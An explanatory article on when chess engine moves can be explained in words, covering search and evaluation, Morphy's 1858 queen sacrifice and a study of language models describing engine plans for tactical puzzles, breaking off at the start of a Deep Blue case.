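# Which Chess Engine Moves Can Be Explained in Words: Forcing Lines and Long-Term Positional Choices

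## What an engine reports about a move, and what an explanation must add

A chess engine is a computer program that takes a position and returns a move. Engines have long played better than any person. The developers of Stockfish, a free engine and the strongest in general use, consider it almost impossible to rate on the human scale, because someone would first have to play it long enough to collect a handful of wins and draws. Along with its move, an engine prints a score for the position and a line of play, the best moves it has found for both sides, but no comment in words. Websites compute labels such as "blunder" and "brilliant" from the engine's numbers.

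Sometimes the line an engine reports is enough to explain a move. If it ends in checkmate after two moves, a beginner can play it out on a board and see why the move works. Other lines run for twenty moves, change little on the board, and end in a position as hard to judge as the first. In a survey of explainable AI in chess, Björnsson (2024) argues that engines don't give reasons for their moves because the field pursued playing strength and neglected making programs that can explain their decisions in terms people understand.

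As a result, people can no longer argue with engines, five-time world champion Viswanathan Anand told Theo Wait of the chess website Lichess in a 2026 interview. They can still disagree, he said, "but we have lost the ability to explain why". *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026), which covers putting engine strategies into English, quotes the remark.

Two other remarks by Anand limit this point. In excerpts that Lichess published from the same interview, he says a player who simply follows the engine's suggestions in an unfamiliar opening is "60% of the way" there, lacking mainly the details and finesses. So an engine's moves are quite useful even without reasons. Players also sometimes lacked reasons before engines came along. On the podcast Conversations with Tyler, Anand recalled that early in his career he very often found the correct move but,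 if pressed, did not really know why it was correct. When a grandmaster cannot explain an engine's move, then, the engine may be only part of the reason, since strong players have never put some of what they know into words.

### Search, evaluation and the best line

Most engines still follow a scheme that the mathematician Claude Shannon set out in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), which divides the choice of a move into search and evaluation. The program searches by trying out moves, replies and further replies, and it evaluates each position where the search stops by giving it a number. The search has to stop somewhere because the number of positions grows so quickly. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side leads to roughly a thousand positions, and Shannon estimated that a forty-move game has about 10^120 possible continuations.

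A small example shows how the two fit together. Suppose White is to move and the engine looks three plies ahead, where a ply is one move by one player: a White move, a Black reply and a second White move. To keep the tree small, each player has only two choices at every turn. The scores below are invented and given in hundredths of a pawn, with positive numbers favouring White.

| White's first move | Black's reply | Scores after White's two possible second moves | White's best |
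|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +30, −20 | +30 |
| A | A2 | +250, +90 | +250 |
| B | B1 | +400, +120 | +400 |
| B | B2 | −150, −310 | −150 |

The engine works backwards from the scores. White makes the last move and takes the higher number of each pair, which gives the right-hand column. Black moves before that and wants the number low, so Black answers A with A1 (+30) rather than A2 (+250), and B with B2 (−150) rather than B1 (+400). White moves first and plays A, because A leads to +30 and B leads to −150. The highest score in the table, +400, does not affect the decision because Black can prevent it. This procedure is called minimax because one side maximises the score and the other minimises it.

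The principal variation is the sequence of best moves for both sides. Here it is A, then A1, then the White move that leads to +30. The engine prints those three moves and the number +30.

The printed line omits eleven of the tree's fourteen moves. Among them are B and B2, the reply that shows B to be bad. A player hoping for the +400 needs to see that reply. The line also leaves out A2, which Black rejected, and White's answer to it. Without that answer, nobody could be sure that A is worth at least +30, because a claim about what White can force has to hold against every reply and the line covers only one. Cui and colleagues make a related point with noughts and crosses, where a fixed set of rules for the second player can hold the draw when the opponent opens in the centre but lose when the opponent opens in a corner. Someone who had watched only the first game would think the rules sound.

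A real engine also examines only part of the tree. It searches to a depth of one ply, then two, then three, discarding branches that look poor (pruning), searching others less deeply (reductions) and following some, such as checks, further than the rest (extensions). According to Stockfish's documentation, version 15.1 at depth 50 considers on average about 1.5 moves per ply and discards more than 90% of the possible moves. At that rate, a search to depth 50 visits about 640 million positions, while an unpruned search with 30 moves a turn would visit a number of positions 74 digits long. The developers acknowledge that the program therefore misses some short checkmates that a plain minimax search would have found at a lower depth. If a move is missing from the printed line, the program may have found a clear refutation, or it may have examined the move only briefly.

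The line also becomes less reliable towards its end. In a search to depth 20, twenty plies of analysis support the first move but only two support the nineteenth, though search extensions make these counts inexact without reversing the pattern. *UCI (=universal chess interface)* (Meyer-Kahlen, 2000), which announced the protocol most engines use to communicate with chess software, includes an example. Its sample output starts from the position after each side has advanced the king's pawn two squares. At depth 2 White's bishop goes to c4 and Black answers with a bishop move. At depth 3 White's move is the same, but Black answers with a knight move. When the user stops the search, the engine recommends a different first move, a knight to f3. Meyer-Kahlen printed the sample to illustrate a format, so it is weak evidence about any actual search. But it shows what a reader should expect, and why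 the protocol describes the principal variation only as "the best line found".

Finally, the line ends in a number. In Shannon's design, that number could be traced to named terms. His evaluation added up the pieces (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn), subtracted half a pawn for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, and added a tenth of a pawn for every legal move available. If the program scored one position half a pawn above another, its owner could check the terms and find, say, that an isolated pawn made the difference. Named features that players cite as reasons, such as an isolated pawn, are motifs. Other examples are an exposed king and a passed pawn, which is one that no enemy pawn can block or capture on its way to promotion. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a neural network, whose output depends much less on the count of pieces. The network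 computes its score from many learned weights, none of which has a label such as "isolated pawn". The score may well reflect the isolated pawn, but nothing in the output identifies it.

### Centipawns and winning chances

The hundredths of a pawn in the table are centipawns, the customary unit of engine scores. A score of +100 once meant an advantage comparable to one extra pawn. Lichess converts centipawns into a chance of winning with a formula fitted to real games. With the constant rounded, and the result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, it reads:

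score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × cp))

where cp is the number of centipawns. Zero gives 50%, 100 centipawns gives about 59% and 300 gives about 75%. In the example above, White's choice of A over B is a choice of 53% over 37%.

The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, which is why Lichess uses it. A player who loses 300 centipawns in an equal position drops from 50% to 25%. A player who goes from +900 to +600 loses the same amount but drops only about six percentage points, and will probably still win. Near equality, 10 centipawns are worth slightly less than one percentage point. Many choices between two reasonable quiet moves involve a difference of about that size, which may be too small to support much of an explanation.

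The formula's "chance of winning" is better read as an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win. An even position between strong engines nearly always ends in a draw, so the 50% at zero makes sense only on that reading. The percentage also depends on who is playing. Lichess fitted its curve to games among players rated about 2300 on its site, and *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, an analysis published there, argues that the curve underestimates how often grandmasters convert an advantage in slow games. Stockfish's developers now scale its evaluations so that an advantage of 1.00 pawn means the engine would win half of such games against itself. If most of the other half are draws, the expected score is around 75%, well above the 59% that Lichess's formula gives for the same evaluation.

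According to course notes from the University at Buffalo, centipawns are particular to each program, and a program may rescale its scores in any way that keeps the moves in the same order. An engine chooses a move by the order alone, so the size of the gap between two moves matters mainly to people reading the output.

### Forcing moves, quiet moves and the rejected alternative

Shannon recognized that his evaluation would be misleading in the middle of an exchange. If White's queen captures Black's queen and Black is about to recapture, White is a whole queen ahead for one ply, and a score taken then would show a winning advantage that vanishes on the next move. He therefore wanted to apply the evaluation only in what he called "quiescent" positions. Such a position, now usually called quiet, has no check and no immediate win of material, so its score can be read without playing out further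 exchanges. Engines now continue through captures at the end of a line until they reach a quiet position. A program that stops at a fixed depth can make serious mistakes. If its search shows that it will lose its queen on the sixth ply, it may give up a rook to delay the loss until the eighth, beyond the depth of its search, and then lose both.

A quiet move gives no check, captures nothing and makes no immediate threat to capture. A forcing move leaves the opponent few acceptable replies, and is usually a check, a capture or a direct threat. A move can be both, because "quiet" describes the move itself and "forcing" depends on the replies available. For example, a move that attacks nothing can still leave the opponent with only one way to avoid disaster.

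This difference affects how much a printed line can explain. After a check with one legal answer, the tree has a single branch, so the line omits nothing at that point. A run of such moves makes the principal variation nearly identical to the tree, and if it ends in mate or with an extra queen, the final score needs no interpretation. After a quiet move, Black may have thirty legal replies, ten of them sensible. The line follows one of the ten and ends in another quiet position, so the case for the move depends mostly on how the engine evaluates that position. Shannon thought that people calculate in much the same way, following particular variations until the position settles and then judging it. The share of the decision that depends on this judgement varies from move to move.

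Many people who ask for an explanation have another move in mind, such as taking a pawn that the engine did not take. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this move and not that one?", where the rejected move is called the foil. Engine scores suit this form of question. Lichess remarks that good moves do not exist from an engine's standpoint. A player can only preserve or reduce the winning chances by moving, because the score before the move already accounts for any strong move available. Calling a move good therefore means that the alternatives are worse, but it does not specify which alternative the explanation should address.

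An engine can also give a score and a line for the foil if the user asks. A later text of the protocol, *The UCI protocol as publicised by Stefan-Meyer Kahlen (ShredderChess)*, lets the user restrict the search to chosen moves for this purpose. It also defines a message for refutations. In its example, White's queen goes to h5 and a Black piece on g6 takes it, which answers the question "why not the queen move?" But the usual settings favour finding the best move over justifying it. The protocol leaves the refutation message off unless the user turns it on, and Stockfish's developers advise against asking for several best lines at once, because the time spent on the others weakens the search for the best move.

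But a foil does not always have a refutation. Suppose the engine's move scores +30, the move the player wanted scores +15, and both lines end in quiet positions with nothing captured. When the player asks "why not?", the engine gives only a difference of fifteen centipawns. In practice, any further reason has to come from a person or a language model that compares the two final positions and looks for a motif that distinguishes them.

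### What to ask of an explanation

People often mean different things when they call an explanation of an engine's move "good". They may mean that it is true of the position. An explanation that cites a weak pawn, for example, is true if the pawn is weak and the weakness matters in that position. They may also mean that the explanation is useful, because it helps a player choose better moves, or that it is faithful, because it reports how the engine actually reached its decision.

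An explanation can easily be faithful or helpful without being both. "The engine prefers A because A leads to +30" faithfully summarises the decision in the table but doesn't help anyone. Shannon described the maxims of chess teaching, such as placing rooks on open files, as generalisations with "only a kind of statistical validity", which particular positions can contradict. Such a maxim may improve a beginner's results over a hundred games and still be false as an account of a particular move.

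Few recent chess studies deal with explanation. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) classified 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026. Nine dealt with explanation, six assessed whether explanations were correct or useful (counted as one category), and five assessed whether they were faithful. No second reader independently coded the whole set, so these counts could be slightly off, though hardly enough to change the conclusion.

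Researchers also disagree on what "faithful" means. Ciancarini and Pareschi use it in the sense just given. Cui and colleagues call a description faithful if it preserves the engine's strategy well enough for a player to pick the intended moves, and they test this by scoring the positions that players reach after reading it. This tests whether the description is useful, and a description could pass while being quite wrong about what happened inside the program.

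Faithfulness differs in some respects from truth and usefulness. The procedure of an engine like Stockfish is public, but a faithful account of a single decision would list several hundred million positions, too many for anyone to read. For engines that rely more heavily on neural networks, researchers have to look inside the network. Jenner and colleagues (2024), cited by Ciancarini and Pareschi, did this with Leela Chess Zero and found that internal signals associated with future moves had a causal effect on the move the network chose. Such findings concern how a program works in general and do not explain a particular bishop move to a puzzled player. The cases that follow, from a forced mate to endgame wins that last hundreds of moves, mainly test truth and usefulness, because an analyst can check a claim against the board and an experimenter can check whether it changes how people play.

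## A forced mate: Morphy's queen sacrifice of 1858

Paul Morphy, the strongest chess player of his day, played what is now called the Opera Game in a box at the opera in Paris, during a performance in October or November 1858. His opponents were the Duke of Brunswick and a French count, Isouard de Vauvenargues, who chose Black's moves together. Morphy sacrificed his queen on move 16 and gave checkmate on move 17. The chess historian Edward Winter has published the moves and the evidence on the date.

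Chess notation names each square by a letter (a to h, from White's left) and a number (1 to 8, from White's side). K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight, and pawn moves have no piece letter. An x marks a capture, + a check and # a mate, and three dots after the move number mark a move by Black. After Black's fifteenth move, the pieces stood as follows, with White to play.

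| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| King | c1 | e8 |
| Queen | b3 | e6 |
| Rook | d1 | h8 |
| Bishop | g5 | f8 |
| Knight | none | d7 |
| Pawns | a2, b2, c2, e4, f2, g2, h2 | a7, e5, f7, g7, h7 |

Morphy played 16.Qb8+, attacking the king along the back row. The king has two empty squares beside it, d8 and e7, and White's bishop covers both. No black piece can block the check on c8 or d8. Black's only legal reply is to take the queen with the knight, 16...Nxb8.

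The capture takes the knight off d7, where it was blocking White's rook, and the rook mates on d8. White's king and seven pawns play no part in the mate. The rook gives check and covers d7, while the bishop on g5 covers e7 and protects the rook, so Black's king cannot take it. Black's own bishop and pawn occupy the king's remaining squares, f8 and f7.

An engine's principal variation for this position would be the three plies 16.Qb8+ Nxb8 17.Rd8#. These moves fully prove that the sacrifice works, because Black's only legal reply is 16...Nxb8 and the line ends in checkmate, which needs no evaluation. After 16...Nxb8, White is ten pawns behind by Shannon's piece values but mates on the next ply.

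The three plies prove that the move works, but they don't show the idea behind it. *The experimental and theoretical validation of a new search algorithm* (Coplan, 1983) describes a program that looks for such ideas by leaving a move out. The program follows two lines in parallel, one with the move and one without, and tries the successful moves from each line in the other until one is illegal or fails. In one of Coplan's test positions, White's first move lures a black rook away from h8. The reason appears only at White's sixth move, a capture on d8 that the rook could have answered from h8.

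This test, applied by hand to Morphy's move, ends after one step. The rook mates on d8 after the queen sacrifice, but cannot get there without it because the knight is in the way. This also answers the contrastive question "why not the rook move at once?", and a beginner can check the answer on a board.

### How many lines a proof must cover

Few winning moves can be proved so briefly, because a proof must cover every reply. *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* (2023), a paper on programs that solve games, describes a winning strategy as a "solution tree", which contains at least one winning move for the attacker at each turn, every possible reply by the opponent, and a win at the end of every branch.

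The number of lines in such a tree therefore depends on how many replies the defender has. If the defender has four turns and every reply is forced, there is one line. With three replies each turn there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 lines, and with 35, a typical number of legal moves in a chess position, there are 1,500,625. The single line an engine prints is the complete proof when every reply is forced, but less than a millionth of the proof when the defender has 35 replies each turn.

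The attacker's half of the tree can't be any smaller, because the proof includes only one attacking move per turn. If the proof also had to include all 35 of the attacker's options at each of four turns, it would have about 2.25 trillion lines.

Proving a position's exact score takes more work than proving a win. Proving that a position is worth +30 requires showing that White can get at least 30 and that Black can hold White to 30. As *Research Re* (2024) explains, each half requires its own solution tree, and in the best case the two trees share a single end position. With 35 moves at every turn over eight plies, the two trees together have 3,001,249 end positions. Proving a forced mate requires only the first tree, because White cannot do better than mate.

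People cannot read trees of this size. Coplan considered printing the machine's search tree but rejected the idea, because the tree might have thousands of branches and mean nothing to the user.

### One sentence for many replies

Annotators shorten a proof by grouping replies. A sentence such as "every other reply loses the queen" can cover dozens of branches if it is true of each one. If three such sentences covered all 35 replies at every turn, the 1,500,625 lines would shrink to 81.

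Morphy's previous move, 15.Bxd7+, captured a rook with check and left Black four legal replies, two of which share one explanation. If the king moves to d8 or e7, White's queen keeps giving check until it can mate on e8 with the king on e7. In the game, Black recaptured with the knight and was mated in two. Recapturing with the queen leads, in a published line of White checks and captures, to a position where White has a queen and seven pawns against a bishop and three pawns.

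That sentence covers three lines, because after 15...Ke7 16.Qb4+ Black can either move the king again or block with the queen. A reader checking it may think that Black's knight on f6 can capture the queen on e8, but the bishop on g5 pins the knight, which cannot move without exposing the king behind it.

A similar sentence is wrong about a position earlier in the game. After 7.Qb3, White's queen and bishop both aim at the pawn on f7. White threatens 8.Bxf7+, which forces the king to d7 or e7, and then 9.Qe6#. This works against 7...Nc6, 7...a6 and 7...h6, but not against every move that leaves f7 undefended. An annotator on the chess site GameKnot says that 7...c6 also allows the mate, but that move vacates c7, and after 8.Bxf7+ Kd7 9.Qe6+ the king escapes there. 7...c6 is still a poor move, because White has won one pawn and can take another with check.

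Adelson-Velsky, Arlazarov and Donskoy discuss this kind of error in *The Method of Analogy* (1988). They write that a person who has studied one position draws conclusions about similar ones by analogy, but that "seemingly insignificant changes in the position" often lead to a substantially different outcome. Before grouping two replies, an analyst has to check whether the difference between them affects the line that is supposed to answer both.

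*A Representation and Some Mechanisms for a Problem Solving Chess Program* (Berliner, 1975) gives a procedure for answering that question. In its worked example, which is close to Morphy's finish, White threatens to sacrifice the queen on the back row and mate with a rook. The program first tries an irrelevant pawn move for Black, which allows the mate. As it works back through the line, it records which white pieces moved, which squares they crossed and landed on, and what they attacked.

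The program then checks the pawn move against this record to see whether the pawn landed on one of those squares, became a target later, or cleared a path. If the move could not have caused the mate, Black already had the problem, and the program concentrates on replies that might address it, such as moving the king, blocking a path or guarding a square. It discards all the others at once, except those that carry a large enough threat of their own. In words, this amounts to "every move that does not deal with the threat on the back row loses to the same mate".

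Berliner also notes that the procedure does not handle indirect defences, which are moves that help only if the opponent goes ahead with the threat. The pawn move 7...c6 is a small example. It neither protects f7 nor blocks anything, and the square it vacates becomes useful only once White has chased the king to d7.

In the board game Go, researchers can prove that some groups are safe. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) defines a relevance zone as a region of the board such that no moves outside it affect the result. If White has a winning answer inside the zone, it works against every Black move outside it. *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games* (2021) therefore replaces all those outside moves with a single "null move", in effect a pass. In its example, three branches cover all of Black's replies.

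Such a boundary is harder to draw in chess. Go stones stay in place until captured, but a bishop can cross the board in one move, and a pawn can change the result by leaving its square.

### Lines and judgment earlier in the game

The case for Morphy's earlier moves is less complete. On move 8 he could have won a pawn with 8.Qxb7, but he brought out a knight instead. The world champion Emanuel Lasker, in a 1907 note that Winter reproduces, thought that winning the pawn was enough to win the game but called it "a butcher's method, not an artist's". 8.Qxb7 has no refutation, and Lasker's objection to it is a matter of taste.

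Two moves later Morphy sacrificed the knight. Black had just attacked his bishop with a pawn. Retreating would have given Black time to develop, so Morphy took the pawn with 10.Nxb5. After 10...cxb5 11.Bxb5+ he had given up a knight for two pawns, which left him a pawn behind by Shannon's count.

Black has five legal replies to this check, and short lines refute three of them. Blocking with the queen, or with the knight from f6, loses the queen for a bishop. White wins it by a different capture in each case, so a reader told only that both replies lose the queen must still find the captures. Blocking on c6 with the other knight loses that knight and then a rook.

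The remaining two replies are harder to settle. If the king goes to d8, White castles with check and, according to the usual annotation, has a winning attack. In the game Black blocked with the knight from b8, and Morphy castled, bringing a rook to d1. This castling move gives no check, so Black has 22 legal replies. One of them, castling queenside, allows mate in two. Black chose 12...Rd8, and here annotators give as a reason that White's bishops pin both black knights and White's rook has an open file. They might add that Black's queen shuts in the bishop on f8. These motifs are all visible on the board, but it takes judgment to say they are worth more than a pawn, although a strong player would make that judgment quickly.

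The moves of the game also don't prove that the sacrifice was sound. Black could have avoided the main line with 10...Qb4+, which forces an exchange of queens. White can answer with 11.Nc3, keeping an extra pawn and better-developed pieces, and annotators say that White wins comfortably. They are probably right, but their line ends long before White has won. The grandmaster John Nunn, whom Winter also quotes, described Morphy's opponents as "two duffers", which is a reason not to assume that they found the best defence. Their strength doesn't matter at move 16, because any player would have had to take the queen.

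A line can explain a move on its own only if it meets two conditions. The defender must have few replies to cover, counting replies as one if a single true sentence answers them all. The line must also end in a position whose value is plain, such as mate or a large gain of material. Morphy's queen sacrifice meets both conditions. His knight sacrifice meets them in three of the five branches after the check on b5. The exchange of queens meets only the first, because the reader has few moves to follow but still has to know how to win with an extra pawn. The move itself need not be a check or a capture, as Réti's endgame study will show.

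## A hundred tactical puzzles put into words

Morphy's queen sacrifice needs only one line, but most combinations need several, which an annotator has to compress into a few sentences that a player can act on. Cui and colleagues tested whether language models can do this. For each of 100 tactical puzzles from Lichess, they had a model describe the engine's plan, then gave the description to a player who tried to solve the puzzle. They rated each description by how well the player did.

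A tactical puzzle is a position, usually from a real game, in which one side can win material, give checkmate or save a bad position by finding the right moves. Lichess uses a program to check that each puzzle has only one winning solution. About half the puzzles in Lichess' *Puzzle Themes* index are two moves long, which means three plies, since the solver moves first and last. Cui and colleagues chose puzzles because good and bad moves in them lead to very different positions, which makes the effect of a description easier to measure.

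### From the engine's tree to a paragraph

For each puzzle, the researchers used Stockfish to build a small tree containing only the engine's best move at each of the solver's turns and its three highest-ranked replies at each of the opponent's. A three-ply puzzle gives seven moves: the solver's first move, three replies and an answer to each. A seven-ply puzzle gives 79, whereas including 35 replies at each of the opponent's turns would give 88,271.

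In one puzzle, a white rook on d6 checks Black's king on d7, and the king can take the rook. The tree for this puzzle has three lines.

| Black's first move | White's reply | Black's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1...Kxd6 | 2.Qxb6, taking the queen | 2...axb6, retaking with a pawn |
| 1...Kxd6 | 2.Bxc6, taking a knight | 2...Qxb7, taking White's queen |
| 1...Kxd6 | 2.Ne8+, a knight check | 2...Rhxe8, taking the knight |

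The researchers gave a language model the position and the tree and asked for a short description that another player could follow. In some runs they supplied the puzzle's theme keywords from Lichess, either with the tree or instead of it. In others the model criticised and rewrote its own description for up to three rounds. They used two OpenAI models, o3 and gpt-oss-120b, and each model both wrote descriptions and played using them.

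### Scoring a description by play

The test then ran as follows, with the puzzle above as the example.

1. The player receives the position and the description, and chooses a move. Suppose it is 1...Kxd6.
2. The engine supplies White's three strongest replies: 2.Qxb6, 2.Bxc6 and 2.Ne8+.
3. The player answers each reply separately, with the description still available, and Stockfish evaluates the three positions that result.
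4. The researchers keep the position that is worst for the player. In a longer puzzle, play continues from there with three new replies. Here the puzzle is over, and that position gives the score.

They use the Lichess formula to convert the final evaluation to a score between 0 and 1, then average the scores over the puzzles. A player who answers two replies correctly and blunders against the third gets the score of the blunder. Following only the worst branch, rather than every branch, also reduces the number of answers the player must give in a seven-ply puzzle from 40 to ten.

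The score is still generous in two ways. A reply outside the engine's top three might confuse the player more than any of the three tested, so the result is an upper limit on how well the player would do against the most awkward opponent. The researchers also used the same three replies in the tree and in the test, so a player who follows the plan meets only replies that the writer has already seen. The test therefore shows whether the words convey the lines in the tree, but gives little idea of how the player would handle a fourth reply.

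### Keywords, trees and sentences

The table gives the average scores, with one standard deviation over five runs. o3 wrote the descriptions in both columns.

| What the player received | o3 as player | gpt-oss-120b as player |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the position | 0.622 ± 0.036 | 0.195 ± 0.048 |
| Theme keywords | 0.611 ± 0.041 | 0.320 ± 0.042 |
| The raw tree | 0.851 ± 0.009 | 0.602 ± 0.033 |
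| A description of the tree | 0.813 ± 0.037 | 0.580 ± 0.040 |
| The description after revision | 0.851 ± 0.014 | 0.654 ± 0.055 |
| Optimum (the engine plays) | 0.877 | 0.877 |

For o3, the worded description closed three-quarters of the gap between unaided play and the optimum, and the raw tree closed nine-tenths. The difference between the two, 0.038, is about as large as the spread between runs, and revising the description removed it. For gpt-oss-120b, the revised description scored above the tree, though the spreads overlap. Putting a tactical plan into words therefore loses a little. The five runs reused the same descriptions, so the spreads measure how much the play varied, not how much a second description of the same puzzle would have differed from the first.

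The weaker player stayed far below 0.877 even with the tree, although the tree held a correct answer to every reply the player would meet if it followed the plan. Scores of this kind always depend on the reader as well as the description, and much of this shortfall must come from the reader. Cui and colleagues found a similar shortfall on 50 positions from xiangqi, or Chinese chess, which o3 plays badly. There o3 scored 0.083 unaided, 0.388 with a description and 0.453 with the tree, against an optimum of 0.651. Copying moves from the tree would have brought o3 close to the optimum, so they suggest that it uses the tree as a hint and still relies on its own play.

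The keywords helped much less than the tree. Lichess labels puzzles by motif, such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and by the phase of the game, the puzzle's length and the size of the advantage to be won. The label "fork" doesn't specify which piece forks, or on which square. o3 scored no better with the keywords than without them, but its score rose by 0.076 when it criticised its own moves and tried again.

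gpt-oss-120b did gain from the keywords. Its score rose by 0.125, well beyond the spread, although the tree was worth 0.407 to the same player. Perhaps a label such as "sacrifice" leads a weak player to consider moves that it would otherwise dismiss. So naming the theme does little for a player who can already find many of the moves, and a weak player still needs the moves themselves.

Descriptions written from the keywords alone varied widely in how much they helped. Those by o3 raised gpt-oss-120b's score to 0.475, partly because o3 had added concrete moves of its own. With descriptions by gpt-oss-120b, o3 scored 0.519, lower than with no help. For the puzzle with the rook on d6, both models recommended illegal queen captures when working from keywords.

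How well revision worked also depended on the writer. In its first description of that puzzle, o3 called the rook on d6 a knight and wrongly marked two of White's replies as checks. The revised version corrected all three errors but added a new one by placing the rook that captures on e8 at g8, when the notation Rhxe8 shows that it comes from the h-file.

When gpt-oss-120b revised its descriptions, o3's score with them fell from 0.795 to 0.678. For the same puzzle, gpt-oss-120b's first description covered all three of White's replies. After three rounds of revision, the description covered none of them and concluded that "the position is already lost for Black", although Black wins material in every line of the tree.

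### A useful description with false reasons

Another puzzle comes from a study with students, described below. White's queen can take a black knight on d5, which Black's queen on d7 protects. Black's king is on e8. This is how o3's description begins:

"Start by playing 1.Qxd5, grabbing the d-pawn and challenging Black's queen."

According to the description, if Black takes the white queen, White plays 2.Nc7+, which attacks both the king and the queen and wins the queen back. If Black plays 1...e6 or 1...Rd8 instead, the description gives 2.Qxd7+, after which White will "come out a full queen ahead".

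The moves match the engine's tree, but two of the statements about them are false. Cui and colleagues point out that the piece on d5 is a knight, not a pawn. The error matters because White wins the knight, whereas with a pawn on d5 the combination would win only a pawn.

The claim that White wins an extra queen is also wrong. After 1...Rd8 2.Qxd7+, Black's rook recaptures on d7, so the players have exchanged queens and White is a knight ahead. o3 had itself written that 1...Rd8 defends Black's queen.

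The puzzle's source textbook explains in one sentence that taking on d5 is a temporary sacrifice that "wins a piece", because the knight fork on c7 regains the queen. This explanation is true and far shorter, but it covers only one of the three replies. A reader who understands that White has already won a knight can probably find the queen exchange without help.

A player who follows o3's text exactly makes the right move against all three replies and gets the highest possible score. A false reason therefore lowers the play-test score only if it leads the player to a wrong move, so someone still has to check the reasons against the board.

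### Thirty students and thirty textbook puzzles

To test whether descriptions help people as they help language models, the researchers gave 30 university students 30 puzzles from *Chess Tactics for Kids*, a 2003 book by Chandler. Each student attempted ten puzzles unaided, ten with the book's printed solutions as the human-written descriptions, and ten with unrevised descriptions by o3. The researchers rotated the groups of puzzles across students so that each puzzle appeared in all three conditions.

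Because the students could not play on against a live engine, they gave a move for every position they would reach by always playing the engine's choice, and the researchers scored the moves afterwards. If a student's move in the worst branch differed from the engine's choice, scoring stopped at the position after that move. The researchers scored o3 by the same rule, so its results below can be compared with the students' results but not with the earlier table.

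| Description | Students, three replies | Students, main reply only | o3, three replies | o3, main reply only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.437 ± 0.133 | 0.452 ± 0.128 | 0.387 ± 0.064 | 0.480 ± 0.057 |
| From the book | 0.531 ± 0.125 | 0.573 ± 0.121 | 0.588 ± 0.047 | 0.646 ± 0.037 |
| By o3 | 0.513 ± 0.124 | 0.604 ± 0.130 | 0.619 ± 0.043 | 0.722 ± 0.000 |
| Optimum | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.722 |

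Both kinds of text helped the students, but much less than they helped o3. Against three replies, o3's descriptions closed about a quarter of the gap between the students' score and the optimum, and more than two-thirds of the gap for o3 itself. o3 had scored slightly below the average student without help.

The book's text did better for students facing three replies, and o3's text did better on the main reply, but neither lead is secure. If the spreads are standard deviations across the students, each average is uncertain by about 0.02, while the two texts differ by 0.018 in one test and 0.031 in the other. The gains over unaided play, between 0.076 and 0.152, are large enough to take more seriously.

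Of the 30 students, 25 reported a Chess.com rating, and every rating group improved with either text. Against three replies, players rated 800 or below rose from 0.396 to 0.494 with the book and to 0.453 with o3's text. Those rated above 1300 rose from 0.553 to 0.622 with the book and to 0.581 with o3's text. The groups are too small to show which kind of player gains most.

### When the opponent leaves the main line

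With its own descriptions, o3 played the principal variation perfectly in every run, scoring the optimum of 0.722. When the test added two more replies, its score fell to 0.619. An experimenter who tested only the principal variation would have concluded that the descriptions conveyed the whole plan.

Some of this fall is automatic, because the test keeps the worst branch, so adding branches can lower a score but never raise it. But the students' scores fell by different amounts: 0.015 without help, 0.042 with the book's text and 0.091 with o3's. Part of the reason may be that a student who misses the first move already has a low score, which extra replies can't reduce much, and unaided students probably missed it more often. Cui and colleagues think the results suggest that o3's text conveys the main line well but may convey the other variations less well than the book does.

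The descriptions in that comparison were at least based on a tree with three replies. A description of the principal variation alone gives the player less information. For the puzzle with the rook on d6, o3 also wrote a version from a tree with one reply. It recommends taking the rook and, if White's queen captures on b6, retaking with the pawn. If White plays 2.Ne8+ instead, Black's queen is still on b6 and the advice about retaking doesn't apply. The player is in check and has to find the rook's capture on e8 without help from the description.

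Covering more replies does not require a much longer description. When the researchers raised the number of replies in this puzzle's tree from one to five, the tree grew from three moves to eleven, but o3's description only roughly doubled. The raw tree grows much faster in longer puzzles, and with six replies at each turn, some trees were too long for o3 to read at once. But a description can also be short because it is incomplete, and in longer puzzles the models sometimes left out whole branches.

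### Newer models and quieter positions

The experiment used a version of o3 from April 2025 and gpt-oss-120b, from the same year. Newer models play better unaided. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) tested several of them on 1,000 tactical puzzles from Lichess and counted a move as a mistake if it lowered expected winning chances by at least 10%. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided a mistake on the first move in 81.9% of the puzzles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 82.5%. They avoided mistakes throughout the full line in 65.1% and 66.9%, respectively. These figures can't be converted into the scores above, and they cover only the line that each model predicted. Still, about a third of the lines contained a mistake, so a good description could probably help these models too.

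The choice of positions is a more serious limit than the age of the models, because every position is a tactical puzzle. About 4% of the puzzles in the Lichess collection are labelled "quiet move", but Lichess defines a quiet move as one that prepares "a hidden and unavoidable threat". Even these puzzles lead within a few moves to something concrete that a description can name.

The test would also be much less sensitive in positions without tactics. If a description leads a player in a level position to choose a quiet move that is 15 centipawns better, the score rises by only about 0.014. o3's average over 100 puzzles varied by 0.037 between runs with identical descriptions, so a gain this small would be undetectable without many more positions or runs.

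Lichess' *Open sourced positional puzzles* offers 2,200 suitable positions, chosen with the help of three strong players because the best move is positional rather than tactical. There is some reason to doubt that the method would carry over to them. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) adapted the method to small positional advantages and found that the reasons it produced held up in new positions no better than those a model gave when asked directly.

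## Why not win the pawns: Deep Blue's choice in 1997

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match in New York. In the second game, Deep Blue could have gone after two pawns. Instead it exchanged a pair of pawns, then moved a bishop to the middle of the board, where the bishop attacked nothing. Unlike the solutions to the tactical puzzles, the bishop move led to no visible gain, so anyone explaining it has to begin with the move that Deep Blue rejected.

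The Los Angeles Times (1997) printed the moves the next day. After Black's thirty-fifth move, the position was as follows, with Deep Blue, as White, to play.

| | White (Deep Blue) | Black (Kasparov) |
|---|---|---|
| King | g1 | g8 |
| Queen | f2 | e8 |
| Rooks | a1, a2 | a8, c8 |
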